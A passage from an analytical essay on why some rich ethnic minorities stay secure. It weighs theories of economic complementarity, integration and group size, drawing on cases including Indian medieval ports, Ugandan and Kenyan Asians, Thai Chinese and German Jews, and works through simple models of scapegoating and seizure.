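Malhotra and Margalit's survey also cannot show that the slump increased hostility, because they did not run the same survey before the crisis. Other evidence suggests that the slump did not increase it. The ADL classed 15 per cent of Americans as antisemitic in 2007 and 12 per cent in 2009. In its 2009 poll, according to Jewish Standard's *The money libel*, 18 per cent thought Jews had too much power in business, compared with the 33 per cent that Weil gives for 1981. Anti-Jewish hate crimes recorded by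 the FBI fell from 1,013 in 2008 to 887 in 2010. The Forward's *Antisemitism and This Recession* also notes the lack of a backlash.

### Indonesia before and after 1997

Indonesia's economy grew by about 7 per cent a year for three decades under Suharto, then shrank by about 13 per cent in 1998. The riots against the Chinese in May 1998 were the worst in many years, which fits the view that growth had protected them. But crowds had also attacked Chinese property in Medan in 1994 and in several Javanese towns in 1996 and early 1997, when the economy was still growing fast. Suharto's government was also collapsing in May 1998, so the loss of political control could have caused the riots as much as the slump did.

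Researchers have separated these two causes in the Pale of Settlement, the western region of the Russian Empire where most of its Jews had to live. Saumitra Jha's *Trading for peace* (2018) summarises a study of the region from 1800 to 1927 by Irena Grosfeld, Seyhun Orcan Sakalli and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya. They found that pogroms broke out when crop failures coincided with political turmoil, but that crop failures did not increase violence against Jews when politics was stable. They think that in stable times Jewish lenders could let peasants delay repayment after a bad harvest, because both sides expected to keep doing business. In a political crisis neither side could count on that, so lenders demanded their money at once.

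This fits the earlier finding that cold seasons led to more attacks on Jews in medieval Europe, especially in weak states. It also fits the United States after 2008, which had a deep recession but a stable government. A slump by itself seems to be a modest danger to a rich minority, but it becomes a serious one when people also stop expecting the existing order to last.

### Jha's theory of complementarity

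Jha's own theory starts from those expectations about the future. In his model, locals and outsiders differ at first only in that outsiders have better opportunities elsewhere. Each period, everyone decides whether to stay, whether to produce anything, and whether to attack someone from either group. A successful attacker takes the victim's profit, but the violence harms both people. If nobody thought about the future, a strong local would attack whenever the expected loot exceeded the harm.

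Among people who think ahead, the incentive to attack a minority depends on whether the two groups compete. A local tailor who drives out a foreign tailor gains the foreigner's customers for years. If he drives out the foreigner who imports his cloth, he pays more for cloth for years. Patience therefore makes people more likely to attack competitors and less likely to attack suppliers. Competitors from a minority are also more tempting targets than local competitors because they have somewhere else to go, so violence is more likely to make them leave.

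Economists call the relation between importer and tailor complementarity, meaning that the minority supplies something that makes the majority's own work more valuable. Jha argues that complementarity keeps the peace for long only if the majority cannot seize or copy its source. Land, machines and cash are easy to seize, and simple skills are easy to copy. Even rare skills may become common in time, and an AI system's skills could in principle be copied at once. A trading network is safer because a thief cannot take its relationships, and a newcomer would find a large network very hard to build.

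Spain is one of Jha's examples of copying. Medieval Spanish kings relied on Jews as administrators and tax collectors, partly because Jews were more likely to be able to read. After riots in 1391, many Jews converted to Christianity, some by force. The converts could do the same work, so the kings had less need of the remaining Jews and expelled them in 1492. In another example, Sascha Becker and Luigi Pascali found that after the Reformation, attacks on Jews increased in Protestant parts of Germany, where Christians could now lend at interest, compared with Catholic parts, where the ban remained. Martin Luther's hostility to Jews could also explain this pattern.

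A mobile minority is also safer if it can credibly threaten to leave. If it has nowhere to go, the majority can rob it and still use its services. So when another country opens its borders, a minority that supplies the majority becomes safer, because its threat to leave is more believable. But a minority that competes with the majority becomes less safe, because violence is more likely to drive it out. Jha admits that this prediction needs more evidence.

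Groups that can't leave may be able to withhold their effort instead. In colonial Mexico, indigenous farmers raised the cochineal insect, the source of a valuable red dye. The insects died easily, and an overseer could not tell whether bad weather or deliberate neglect had killed them, so force did not work well and the Spanish had to pay the farmers. Alberto Diaz-Cayeros and Jha found that indigenous populations in 1790 were 61 per cent larger in places that produced the dye than in similar places that did not.

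Both sides also have to share the gains. A small group of traders who face little competition can keep most of the profit, which gives everyone else less to lose by attacking them. Jha thinks this left the Chinese in Indonesia and the Asians in East Africa vulnerable, whose family networks were closed to outsiders. Competition within the minority can spread the gains by lowering prices. Schools, hospitals and joint businesses can spread them too. He contrasts these with payments to a ruler, which benefit few people and may encourage the ruler to allow an occasional riot to remind the minority that it needs his protection.

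### A worked example

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how these conditions fit together. It is not Jha's own model. The majority gains *g* every year from trading with the minority. It could instead seize the minority's property once, for a gain of *S*, and lose the trade. From the following year it would produce *r* a year by doing the minority's work itself. The discount factor *d* is the value today of one unit received next year, so a more patient majority has a higher *d*.

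If it trades forever, the majority receives

g + dg + d²g + … = g / (1 − d)

If it seizes the property now, it receives

S + dr / (1 − d)

Restraint pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives

g ≥ (1 − d)S + dr

The right-hand side is the smallest yearly gain from trade that makes restraint worthwhile.

| Situation | d | S | r | g needed | Actual g | Does restraint pay? |
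|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The majority cannot copy the work | 0.9 | 20 | 0 | 2.0 | 3 | Yes |
| It can copy much of the work | 0.9 | 20 | 2 | 3.8 | 3 | No |
| It cannot copy the work but is less patient | 0.8 | 20 | 0 | 4.0 | 3 | No |
| It cannot copy the work but gets little of the gain | 0.9 | 20 | 0 | 2.0 | 1 | No |
| It can copy the work, but half the wealth is out of reach | 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 2.8 | 3 | Yes |

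The third row suggests why a political crisis is so dangerous. The minority's work is as valuable as before, but people give less weight to the future benefits of trade when they don't expect it to continue. The last row shows the value of keeping wealth abroad or in a form that is easy to move.

Economic growth can make a minority more or less secure. It may raise *g*, because a richer majority buys more from the minority. But a richer majority is also better educated and has more capital, so it can more easily do the minority's work itself, which raises *r*. Jha similarly argues that public education may have made educated minorities easier to replace.

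A serious problem with the calculation is that a majority does not decide as one person. The people who seize a shop keep it, while all of the shopkeeper's customers lose his services. An official or a rival trader may therefore gain from an attack that makes the country as a whole poorer. The decision also depends on people's beliefs about *r*, which can be wrong. Indonesia's government learned how hard its Chinese rice traders were to replace only after cancelling their contracts.

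Uganda's Asians were hard to replace, and the economy suffered badly without them, but Amin could reward soldiers and supporters by giving them the Asians' businesses. Jha suggests that Amin cared less about the future because he was facing an invasion from Tanzania. However, Amin announced the expulsion in August 1972, and the invasion came in September. An explanation would also be very hard to refute if it assumed that rulers cared less about the future whenever they attacked a useful minority.

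### Evidence from India's medieval ports

Jha's main evidence comes from Indian ports where Muslims once had an advantage in trade that Hindus could not copy. The pilgrimage to Mecca created a huge textile market that only Muslims could enter. From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims dominated shipping from India to the Middle East. Any Muslim, even a recent convert, could join the pilgrimage routes, so traders competed and local people got better prices. Hindus could, however, copy inland trade in stages, with each trader covering part of the route.

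Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, used travellers' accounts, a Mughal census and colonial gazetteers to identify 59 towns that had been medieval trading ports. He compared Hindu–Muslim riots in these towns between 1850 and 1950 with those in 476 other towns. Europeans had ended the Muslim advantage in overseas trade some two centuries before this period. About 10 per cent of the ports had at least one riot, compared with 42 per cent of the other towns. The ports were poorer on average and more religiously mixed, which many researchers would expect to make them more violent.

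Jha's often quoted result, that ports had about a fifth as many riots as similar towns, comes from comparing 248 towns with complete records. The comparison controls for location, distance from rivers and the coast, and natural disasters. When Jha adds further controls or looks only at towns near the coast, the estimates range from under a third as many riots to about a hundredth. The evidence that ports had fewer riots is therefore stronger than the evidence for how many fewer.

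Jha also examined 53 towns that had natural harbours but never became medieval ports. Of these, 17 per cent had a riot, compared with 10 per cent of medieval ports. Much of the gap between ports and other towns may therefore come from being on the coast, and the remaining difference could be due to chance in groups of this size.

Muslim traders may also have chosen towns that were already tolerant. To address this, Jha used natural harbours as an instrument, something that affects where trade took place but should not affect riots in any other way. Medieval ships needed shelter from the monsoon, and 81 per cent of the ports were near an inlet on the old coastline. Jha estimated the effect of trade using only the part of port location that these inlets explain. The results again suggest fewer riots in ports, but most are imprecise. Of his six estimates of the effect on whether a town had any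 riot, only one is distinguishable from zero, and only weakly.

Two further checks support his account. Towns that were overseas ports in 1907 had no fewer riots than others, so being a port does not by itself explain the effect. Thirteen medieval ports had silted up by 1901 and could no longer receive ships, yet they were about as peaceful as the other medieval ports. Towns where the Mughal emperors had established mints had roughly twice as many riots as similar towns. Jha attributes this to competition between Hindus and Muslims for the rulers' patronage.

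Between 1950 and 1995, the medieval ports had about half as many riots as similar towns. The gap may have narrowed partly because many Muslims fled the towns with the worst relations during the partition of 1947, leaving fewer people there to attack. The ports' advantage was greater in years when nearby farm wages were low, the opposite of what one would expect if prosperity were keeping the peace there.

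### What happened in Gujarat in 2002

In February 2002, a train fire at Godhra, in Gujarat, killed dozens of Hindu passengers. The riots that followed killed more than a thousand people, most of them Muslims. Jha finds that towns that had been medieval ports were 25 percentage points less likely to have riots than similar towns. In Ahmedabad, a former capital whose craftsmen had depended on Muslim rulers, rioting lasted 24 days and killed more than 324 people. Surat, a former port with a similar proportion of Muslims, had much less violence.

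In *Unfinished Business*, Jha (2013) connects these differences with elections. Towns where the previous state election had been close were more likely to have riots, but this effect was weaker in medieval ports. The Bharatiya Janata Party, the state's Hindu nationalist governing party, gained votes after the riots in towns with a history of competition between Hindus and Muslims. Port constituencies swung against it by more than seven percentage points relative to other places. Politicians thus had less to gain from violence where the two communities had a history of useful trade.

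However, riots in Surat in December 1992 killed well over a hundred people, mostly in new industrial districts full of recent migrants rather than in the old port city. Local habits of cooperation may not extend to people who arrive later.

### How far the port study applies to rich minorities

Muslims in these towns had lost their special position in trade long before the riots that Jha counts, so their work at the time did not protect them, though people often cite the study as evidence that it did. He attributes the peace to customs and organisations that had grown up around the old trade, such as guilds that included both religions, joint businesses and apprenticeships that kept each group in its own line of work. In a 2005 survey, Muslims in districts with medieval ports owned about as much as their non-Muslim neighbours. They made up about 18 per cent of the population but nearly 40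 per cent of small traders.

One such organisation belongs to the Bohras, a Muslim trading community with a long history in Surat. Their clergy coordinate charity and disaster relief for people of any religion, and advise members on which trade to enter. A Bohra man told Jha that an apartment complex in a mostly non-Muslim part of the city had refused to rent to him because he was Muslim, but welcomed him when he said he was a Bohra.

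The Bohras are often well off, but most Muslims in the study were not rich, and many of the towns were poor. Jha also measured riots, not seizures of property or expulsions. He did not count Bombay, the Parsis' main home, as a medieval port, because it developed under European rule. His study is good evidence that a history of mutually useful trade can reduce religious violence, but only indirect evidence about the safety of rich minorities.

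American Jews fit his theory badly. Many worked in medicine, law and retailing, where other Americans could do the same work and often wanted the same jobs. They were therefore competitors under his theory, which predicts attempts to drive them out. The quotas at universities and medical schools were a mild version of this, but they ended, and American Jews stayed secure while still competing for those places.

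The Lebanese fit better in that they had a credit network that was hard to copy and relatives in neighbouring countries who gave them somewhere to go. But they kept their businesses within the family, so the gains were not widely shared. Despite their advantages, Ghana's governments still acted against them.

The Parsis fitted the theory well when they were brokers between Europeans and Indians and merchants in the China trade. Their later wealth was in mills, banks and an airline, which a government could seize. Their skill in running such businesses was harder to replace. When the government nationalised Air India, it took ownership but kept J. R. D. Tata as chairman.

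## Whether political and social integration explains their security

Uganda's Asians did work the country needed, but few of the people who governed it were their relatives, colleagues or political allies. A common explanation for the security of the Parsis and American Jews is that they had such ties. People call this integration, but the word covers several kinds of tie that protect a minority in different ways.

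### Citizenship, office, marriage and favour

Equal citizenship gives members of a minority a vote and a right to stay. Ghana forced Omar Captan out by withdrawing his residence permit, which a citizen does not need. But officials can cancel citizenship papers too, and people who hesitate to apply for them may look disloyal.

Public office gives a minority early warning of hostile plans and a chance to argue against them, but it may do little to protect property. Tanzania's finance minister in 1971, Amir Jamal, was Asian. *The new position of East Africa's Asians* (Tandon and Raphael, 1973, updated 1984) reports that in April of that year his government took over all rented buildings worth 100,000 shillings (about £5,800) or more. Most of the owners were Asian.

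Intermarriage gives people in the majority relatives to protect and makes the minority harder to single out, but the minority may gradually disappear as a separate community. Marriage has to be voluntary to count as integration. In Zanzibar, President Abeid Karume tried to force Asian women to marry Africans, which was a form of persecution.

A ruler's patronage works faster than the other three because the majority does not have to accept the minority first. For the same reason, it can make the majority more hostile. In *The Asian Question* (2022), the political scientist Mahmood Mamdani, whom Amin expelled in 1972, describes such an arrangement in today's Uganda. He writes that the 1995 constitution barred Asians from citizenship by birth, while President Museveni called them "investors" and gave them privileges that African businesspeople did not have. As a result, Asians felt insecure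 and other Ugandans resented them. In April 2007, people in Kampala protested against a plan to give part of a protected forest to an Asian-owned sugar company. The protest turned into attacks on Indians and their shops, and three people died.

### A model of scapegoating

*Violence against Rich Ethnic Minorities* (Bramoullé and Morault, 2021) uses a mathematical model to work out when a ruler would sacrifice a rich minority to an angry crowd. In the model, a small elite governs and lives on income such as oil revenue or foreign aid. A rich minority runs the part of the economy that the elite can tax. The poor majority earns little and pays no tax.

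The elite first sets a tax on the minority and promises a payment to each poor person. The poor then choose whether to stay quiet, attack the elite or attack the minority. They still receive the payment if they attack the minority, but not if they overthrow the elite. Violence destroys a share μ of everything the poor would otherwise have. This share is low when people can organise easily, for example in a political crisis.

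Each poor person compares three amounts:

- stay quiet: y + t
- attack the elite: (1 − μ)(y + E/n)
- attack the minority: (1 − μ)(y + t + M/n)

Here y is a poor person's income, t is the payment and n is the number of poor people. E is the elite's total income before it makes the payments, and M is the minority's total income after tax.

In one of Bramoullé and Morault's numerical examples, 1,000 poor people earn 2 each, the minority earns 3,000 in all, and the elite has 5,000 before taxes. Because taxes are costly to collect, the elite does best with a tax rate of one third, which brings in 500 after costs. The table applies these numbers to three values of μ.

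| Share that violence destroys (μ) | What the elite does | Elite's total | Minority's total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Taxes the minority and pays the poor nothing | 5,500 | 2,000 | Peace |
| 0.5 | Taxes the minority and pays the poor 1,750 | 3,750 | 2,000 | Peace |
| 0.3 | Cancels the tax and pays the poor 2,000 | 3,000 | 0 | The poor attack the minority |

In the last row, the elite could still buy peace, but it would have to pay the poor 3,250 and would keep only 2,250. It does better by making the minority the target. With the tax cancelled, the poor get 5,000 from attacking the minority, made up of 3,000 plus the payment of 2,000. They would also get 5,000 from attacking the elite, and by assumption they attack the minority when the gains are equal. With these numbers, the elite switches from buying peace to scapegoating when μ falls below 0.4. If the minority is much richer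 than the elite even after tax, the elite doesn't have to do anything to make the minority the target.

### What mixed marriages change

Bramoullé and Morault then suppose that some members of the elite marry into the minority and care about their spouses' incomes. Shared schools and workplaces could create similar concern. The elite now gives the minority's income a weight of

β = αf / (1 + α(1 − f))

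where f is the share of the elite's marriages that are mixed and α is the weight a person gives to a spouse's income. The elite taxes the minority less, which also leaves the elite with less for a crowd to take. It may also protect the minority when it is not in danger itself. Oddly, it does this by raising the minority's taxes, so that the minority is less worth robbing.

Violence becomes less likely as β rises, but the effect can be small. If a fifth of the elite's marriages are mixed and people give a spouse's income half the weight of their own, β is about 0.07. With the numbers used above, this lowers the point at which the elite sacrifices the minority only from 0.40 to about 0.38.

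Marriages between the minority and the poor also discourage violence, because attackers would be hurting their own relatives. These marriages make it harder for the elite to scapegoat the minority, so a ruler who fears revolt may try to prevent them.

### Where the model applies

The model depends most on the assumption that a crowd attacks one rich group and spares the other. If people see the elite and the minority as a single group, the elite cannot deflect anger onto the minority. Bramoullé and Morault suggest that this happened in Indonesia, where Suharto protected the Chinese for decades but crowds attacked them as he fell. But Suharto's ties were with a few magnates, through joint ventures and golf, which is patronage rather than integration. The model doesn't distinguish the two, since either can give a ruler a reason to care about the minority's income. They differ in how long they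 last, because a president's business partners lose their protector when he loses power, while thousands of ordinary marriages between the two groups continue.

The model also assumes that the elite acts as one person, that the minority cannot defend itself, and that the country is not a democracy. It therefore cannot directly explain the security of American Jews or of Parsis since 1947. Where the poor can vote, they can tax the rich without rioting, and politicians fear losing elections more than being overthrown. In the economist Edward Glaeser's model of hatred in elections, politicians who favour redistribution can gain by spreading hostile stories about a rich minority, but voters who deal with its members have more reason to check whether the stories are true.

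Bramoullé and Morault offer only tentative evidence. They compare non-democracies and find that minorities were involved in more conflict where they were rich, particularly if they were also culturally distinct. Some of these differences are not statistically significant, and the conflict data include violence that minorities started. The data also measure cultural difference but not marriage or office-holding.

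Madagascar is a closer comparison because it has two long-settled trading minorities of similar wealth. The older Chinese community is mostly Catholic and has often married Malagasy people, while the Indian community has kept to itself. Kidnappers and looters have attacked the Indians more, though kidnappers may simply choose the families they think can pay most.

### Asians in Kenya and Uganda

The Asians of Kenya and Uganda were similar in most respects. Most descended from Gujarati or Punjabi migrants, and they dominated retail trade and hardly ever married Africans. At independence both countries gave those who were not automatically citizens two years to register. Most waited until the last few months, and both governments then held up their applications.

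Kenya also put pressure on its Asians earlier than Uganda did. From 1967 it required non-citizens to have work permits and restricted where they could trade and what they could sell. Uganda copied these laws in 1969. By then Kenya's Asian population had fallen by 21 per cent since 1962, from 176,613 to 139,037, while Uganda's had fallen by 4 per cent since 1961. Tandon estimated that about 105,000 Asians were left in Kenya in 1973, of whom 65,000 were citizens. In Uganda, about a third were citizens in 1969. Kenya's share was probably higher partly because so many non-citizens had already left.

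Citizenship did not protect Uganda's Asians. Amin's announcements in August 1972 were inconsistent about whether citizens had to leave, but officials then made citizens queue to have their papers checked. Tandon and Raphael estimate that officials took away 15,000 people's papers. Mamdani had registered as a citizen at independence and lost his nationality too. COMPAS's *Four decades after the expulsion of Ugandan Asians* reports that many people with a claim to Ugandan citizenship became stateless. A few Asians stayed, including the businessman Amirali Karmali, according to Daily Monitor's *Asian dilemma too white for Uganda too black for Britain*.

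Amin accused the Asians of keeping apart and refusing to let their daughters marry Africans. Tandon, who had taught in Kampala until early 1972, admits that many Asians felt superior to Africans, but he denies that this was the main reason for the expulsion. He points out that Africa's own ethnic groups had not merged with one another. He thinks African traders who wanted the Asians' business mattered more. In 1959 one of them, Augustine Kamya, led a boycott of Asian shops in Uganda. During the seven-month boycott, African businessmen took over shops and transport services in small towns, while about 10,000 African workers lost their jobs. Intermarriage would not have removed the traders' motive. Kenya's Asians were just as separate socially, so separateness cannot explain why only Uganda expelled its Asians.

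Popular feeling does not explain their security well either. Awaaz Magazine's *Far From Thought* reports that many Tanzanians admired Amin's expulsion order and hoped for something similar at home, but their government did not follow his example.

The leaders' incentives differed more. President Jomo Kenyatta wanted to create a class of African capitalists. Many of these capitalists were politicians and senior officials who went into partnership with rich Asians. Kenyatta's laws pushed out small traders, but a general expulsion would have hurt his supporters' businesses. In his 1984 update, Raphael writes that these partnerships gave the Asians "a friend at court". Amin's supporters, by contrast, stood to gain the Asians' businesses. In a later book, reviewed in Compact's *Slow Poison*, Mamdani calls the expulsion an organised "collective theft".

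In 1970 Amin's predecessor, Milton Obote, offered to process about 12,000 delayed citizenship applications from Asians if Britain admitted more of the Asians who held British passports. Tandon thinks a deal was close when Amin seized power in January 1971. Amin expelled the Asians nineteen months later, although they had not become less integrated in that time.

The partnerships did not protect everyone in Kenya. In February 1982 President Daniel arap Moi, Kenyatta's successor, blamed Asian traders for food shortages. That August, during a failed coup, crowds looted Asian shops and homes and raped several Asian women. Bramoullé and Morault see this as an example of their theory, since the crowds attacked Asians and Moi stayed in office until 2002. Uganda fits the model less well, because no crowd was threatening Amin and the state itself took the property, which the elite in the model never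 does.

### The Chinese of Thailand

The Chinese in Thailand are the usual example of a rich minority that became safe by joining the majority. The anthropologist William Skinner, who worked there in the 1950s, found that few great-grandchildren of Chinese immigrants still thought of themselves as Chinese.

In Skinner's account, most early immigrants were men, and many married Thai women. In the nineteenth century their sons could live as Chinese, wearing a pigtail and paying a special tax every three years, or as Thais, who owed labour to a patron. Buddhism made it easier for Chinese and Thais to marry and worship together. The kings gave noble titles to rich Chinese tax collectors, so an ambitious family could rise by becoming Thai. Skinner contrasted this with Java, where the Dutch rulers gave the Chinese a legal status above that of the Javanese, so a Chinese family had little to gain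 by joining the majority.

This account makes Thailand sound more welcoming than it was. In 1914 King Vajiravudh published an essay calling the Chinese "the Jews of the East". After Phibun Songkhram became prime minister in 1938, his government closed almost all Chinese schools and newspapers, brought trades such as tobacco under state control and deported many Chinese. In 1941 it ordered foreigners out of several military areas. Governments reserved some occupations for Thais during and after the war, and in 1952 Phibun raised the yearly registration fee for foreigners from 20 to 400 baht.

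Most of these laws applied to foreigners, so Chinese people born in Thailand could often escape them by using their Thai citizenship and taking a Thai name. The Chinese therefore became Thai partly because they could and partly because the government punished those who did not. Patronage also mattered, and Skinner found that Chinese business leaders in the 1950s gave generals and police chiefs seats on their companies' boards.

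The sociologists Chan Kwok Bun and Tong Chee Kiong later argued that Skinner had exaggerated the assimilation. They pointed out that many people with Thai names and Thai passports still kept Chinese customs at home and did business through Chinese networks. If Chan and Tong are right, a minority may not have to give up its identity to be safe, as long as its members can also live as part of the majority.

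### German Jews before 1933

The German Jews are the strongest case against the idea that integration guarantees a minority's security. In 1933 they numbered about half a million, less than 1 per cent of the population. They had been equal citizens since 1871, earned well above the average and made up about a sixth of the country's lawyers. Around 100,000 had served in the First World War. Hugo Preuss, a Jewish lawyer, drafted the constitution of 1919. At least a quarter of the Jews who married in the early 1930s had a non-Jewish spouse.

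Their place in politics was more recent and less secure than their citizenship. Before 1918 the army and higher civil service accepted few unbaptised Jews. Walther Rathenau became foreign minister in 1922, and right-wing assassins killed him within five months.

Adolf Hitler's government removed these protections by law. In April 1933 it dismissed most Jewish civil servants. In 1935 it reduced Jews to subjects without political rights and banned new marriages between Jews and non-Jews. German Jews in 1933 were by most measures better integrated than the Parsis, who seldom married outsiders, so integration alone cannot explain why the Parsis were safe.

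Integration could still lower the risk without removing it, and the Nazi period provides some evidence that it did. The regime put off deporting most Jews who were married to non-Jews, partly because it did not want to upset their non-Jewish relatives. By late 1944 almost all the Jews still living legally in Germany had a non-Jewish spouse. In early 1943 the Berlin police detained many Jewish men with non-Jewish wives in a building on Rosenstrasse, and the wives protested outside for days. The police released most of the men, although historians disagree about whether the protest was the reason.

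Hitler's party never won more than 37 per cent of the vote in a fully free election, and many of its voters supported it more out of concern about unemployment and communism than out of hostility to Jews. He became chancellor after conservative politicians persuaded the president to appoint him. Good relations with most of the majority may therefore make attacks by ordinary people less likely without preventing a hostile group from taking over the state.

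### Whether security comes first

Integration may also be a result of security. Bramoullé and Morault point out that a minority that has suffered violence may choose to stay apart, because a close community finds it easier to leave and start again elsewhere. The Lebanese in West Africa, who relied on relatives in other countries and on ties to politicians, fit this description. If danger discourages minorities from integrating, integrated minorities will tend to be safer even if integration does not protect them.

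The history of American Jews partly supports the view that integration explains security. In the Pew Research Center's 2020 survey, 18 per cent of married Jews who had wed before 1980 had a non-Jewish spouse, compared with 61 per cent of those who had wed since 2010. Hostility had already fallen by the mid-1960s, before most of this intermarriage. Political ties, such as the alliance with black civil rights organisations, came earlier.

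Kenya officially recognised its Asians long after they had shown that they would stay. In 1973, Tandon asked why they could not count as one more tribe. On 21 July 2017, less than three weeks before an election, President Uhuru Kenyatta declared them the country's 44th tribe in the Kenya Gazette's *Presidential Proclamation in the matter of the petitions by the Asian community* (2017). The interior minister still told them to integrate with the rest of the country, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya officially gets the 44th tribe*.

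The order was different for the Parsis, who had produced prominent nationalists decades before independence. In Thailand, too, widespread intermarriage came before the hostile laws of the 1930s. Thailand also offers a possible test of whether intermarriage made the Chinese there safer. From the early twentieth century, many more Chinese women migrated there, so fewer Chinese men married Thai women, for reasons unrelated to their safety. Official hostility grew in the following decades. But total Chinese immigration and Chinese nationalism were growing in the same years, and either could have caused the hostility.

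## Whether small size explains their security

About one in 20,000 people in India is Parsi. Until recent decades Parsis seldom married outsiders, so social integration does not explain their security well. A simpler explanation is that there are too few of them to trouble anyone.

Small numbers could protect a minority in three ways. If a huge majority divided up the group's property, each person would get very little. The group cannot win an election, so politicians have no reason to fear its votes. And most people never meet its members, so few resent them over high rent or unpaid debts.

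But Bonacich lists small numbers among the reasons middleman minorities lose. Both views may be right, since a group's size can affect both how much a majority wants to attack it and how easily the majority can do so.

### Blalock's theory of threat

Hubert Blalock, the sociologist who named middleman minorities, also made the best-known argument that larger minorities meet more hostility. In 1967 he wrote, mainly about black and white Americans, that a majority uses its power to protect its advantages and tightens its control as the minority grows.

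Dollar's *Racial Threat Theory* (2014) describes three kinds of threat in Blalock's work. Workers fear for their jobs and wages (economic threat), elites fear losing power (political threat), and people of every class associate the minority with crime (symbolic threat). Blalock relied mostly on the first two and used the minority's share of the population to measure them. As that share grew, he expected hostility from economic competition to rise quickly and then level off, and hostility from political threat to rise slowly and then faster. A minority of 1 or 2 per cent would therefore pose almost no political threat, but people who compete with it might already resent it.

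The theory is harder to apply to a rich minority. According to Dollar, Blalock thought political threat was greatest where the minority was nearly as well off as the majority, because money brings political influence. A minority that is richer than the majority could seem much more threatening than its size alone would make it. For example, the five Lebanese diamond dealers around Siaka Stevens had far more influence in Sierra Leone than five ordinary voters.

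### Evidence for and against the theory

Older American research mostly supports Blalock. *Racial Threat and Partisan Identification* cites studies that linked a larger black population to more lynching and more resistance to school desegregation. Dollar reviews later work on the justice system and finds mixed results. American suburbs with a larger black share employ more police even at the same crime rate, but in a comparison of 11 developed countries, only the United States showed a link between minority numbers and the size of the police force. Federal courts sentenced Hispanic defendants most harshly where Hispanics were a tiny share of the population, the opposite of what Blalock would expect.

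Research on attitudes to immigrants is no clearer. In *Does Size Really Matter?* (2017), Pottie-Sherman and Wilkes collected 487 estimates of the effect of group size on prejudice from 55 studies. More than half of the estimates showed no relationship, while some of the rest linked larger groups to more prejudice and others to less.

Violence matters more than attitudes for judging security. Cikara, Fouka and Tabellini (2022), in *Hate crime towards minoritized groups increases as they increase in sized-based rank*, examined hate crimes by white offenders against black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab people in American counties between 1990 and 2010. They found that hate crimes against a group depended on its size rank among local minorities as well as its share of the population. When a group moved from fourth largest to largest, it suffered about one more hate crime per 100,000 county residents,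 an increase about as large as the average rate. If this holds elsewhere, a tiny minority is safer in a country that also has much larger ones, as India does. But the study did not include Jews, and American polls from the 1940s give little support to the idea that larger minorities drew hostility away from them.

Cikara and colleagues divide the number of crimes by all the residents of a county, so their rate does not measure the risk to each member of the group. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Steven Messner* summarises a study in which the rate at which attackers targeted black people fell as the black share of a county's population rose. Both results can be true. Suppose a county of 100,000 people has 1,000 black residents and one attack a year, and later has 10,000 black residents and three attacks a year. The county's rate has tripled, but the risk to each black resident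 has fallen from one in 1,000 to one in about 3,300. A very small minority may therefore suffer few attacks in total while each member is at greater risk.

Large numbers can also deter attackers. *Violent Backlash to Political Reform* (Castañeda Dower, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2025) examines anti-Jewish pogroms in 1,370 settlements in the Pale of Settlement. In October 1905 Tsar Nicholas II issued a manifesto that promised a parliament and civil rights, and many supporters of the old order blamed Jews for it. Of the 254 pogroms in the sample between May 1904 and June 1906, 160 took place in the month after the manifesto.

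The increase was smaller where Jews were a larger share of the population. Where their share was 26 percentage points higher, the chance of a pogrom after the manifesto was lower by more than a third of its average. Castañeda Dower and colleagues think people hesitated to attack a community that could fight back. Before the manifesto, however, places with a larger Jewish share had slightly more pogroms. Size may therefore increase hostility in ordinary times but discourage attacks in a crisis. Almost all the settlements were at least 10 per cent Jewish, so the study provides little evidence about minorities as small as the Parsis or American Jews.

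Pogroms in Poland in 1941 suggest that a minority's political aims can matter as much as its numbers. *Deadly Communities* (Kopstein and Wittenberg, 2010) examined 231 localities in the Soviet-occupied east of the country and found that pogroms broke out in 37 of them after Germany invaded. Antisemitism cannot explain why some towns had pogroms and others did not, because it was common almost everywhere, as *Nazi guards weren't the only ones killing Jews during the Holocaust* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) points out. Pogroms were more likely where more Jews had voted in the 1920s for parties that wanted cultural autonomy for minorities. Robbery was also an important motive, and Jews made up more than 70 per cent of Poles employed in commerce. The Parsis, at a few thousandths of a per cent of the population, can hardly demand autonomy, which is one way in which small size may protect them.

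### How much a majority could gain by seizure

The gain from seizing a minority's wealth is easy to calculate. Suppose the minority is a share *p* of the population and its members own *k* times the national average per head. It then owns a share *pk* of the country's wealth. If the rest of the population, a share 1 − *p*, divides all of this equally, each person gains

pk / (1 − p)

times the average wealth.

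The table applies the formula to three cases. The values of *k* are illustrative because no one has reliably measured the wealth of these communities. The last row treats Chua's highest estimate of the Chinese share of Indonesia's private economy as if it were a share of wealth.

| Minority resembling | p | k | Gain per member of the majority, as a share of average wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsis in India | 0.00005 | 50 | 0.25% |
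| Jews in the United States | 0.02 | 3 | 6% |
| Chinese in Indonesia | 0.03 | 23 | 71% |

If average wealth is $10,000, robbing the first minority would bring each person $25. The actual gain would be smaller, since looters destroy property and owners take some of it abroad. But robbing the third minority, which is also small, would bring each person $7,100. The gain depends mainly on the minority's share of national wealth, so a group's small size makes seizure unprofitable only if its total wealth is small too.

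The average also misleads because nobody divides seized property equally, and a few people with a strong motive can be enough to bring about a seizure if everyone else is indifferent. In a country of a billion people, the first minority would have 50,000 members, who would together own 2.5 million times the average person's wealth. If 10,000 officials, soldiers and business rivals took all of it, each would get $2.5 million. The white vegetable growers of Salinas similarly had much more to gain from the removal of Japanese Americans than other Californians did.

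The costs of an attack matter as well. Suppose that robbing each of a minority's *n* members brings in *k* and costs *c* because they resist. The attack as a whole also has a fixed cost *F*, such as investors leaving the country or other governments imposing sanctions. It pays if

n(k − c) > F

Suppose the net gain per person robbed, *k* − *c*, is 40 times average wealth, and the fixed cost, *F*, is 100,000 times average wealth. Robbing 500 people then brings in 20,000, which is less than the fixed cost, while robbing 50,000 people brings in two million. Small size therefore protects a minority if rulers care about the fixed cost. Rulers who do not care about investors or foreign opinion lack this reason to hold back. A small group may also be easier to attack, per member, because it has few votes and few relatives in the police or army.

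### Why a small minority can seem large

The argument that people will ignore a small minority assumes that they know it is small. In January 2022 the polling firm YouGov asked Americans to estimate the size of various groups. On average, they thought 30 per cent of American adults were Jewish and 27 per cent Muslim. The true figures are about 2 and 1 per cent.

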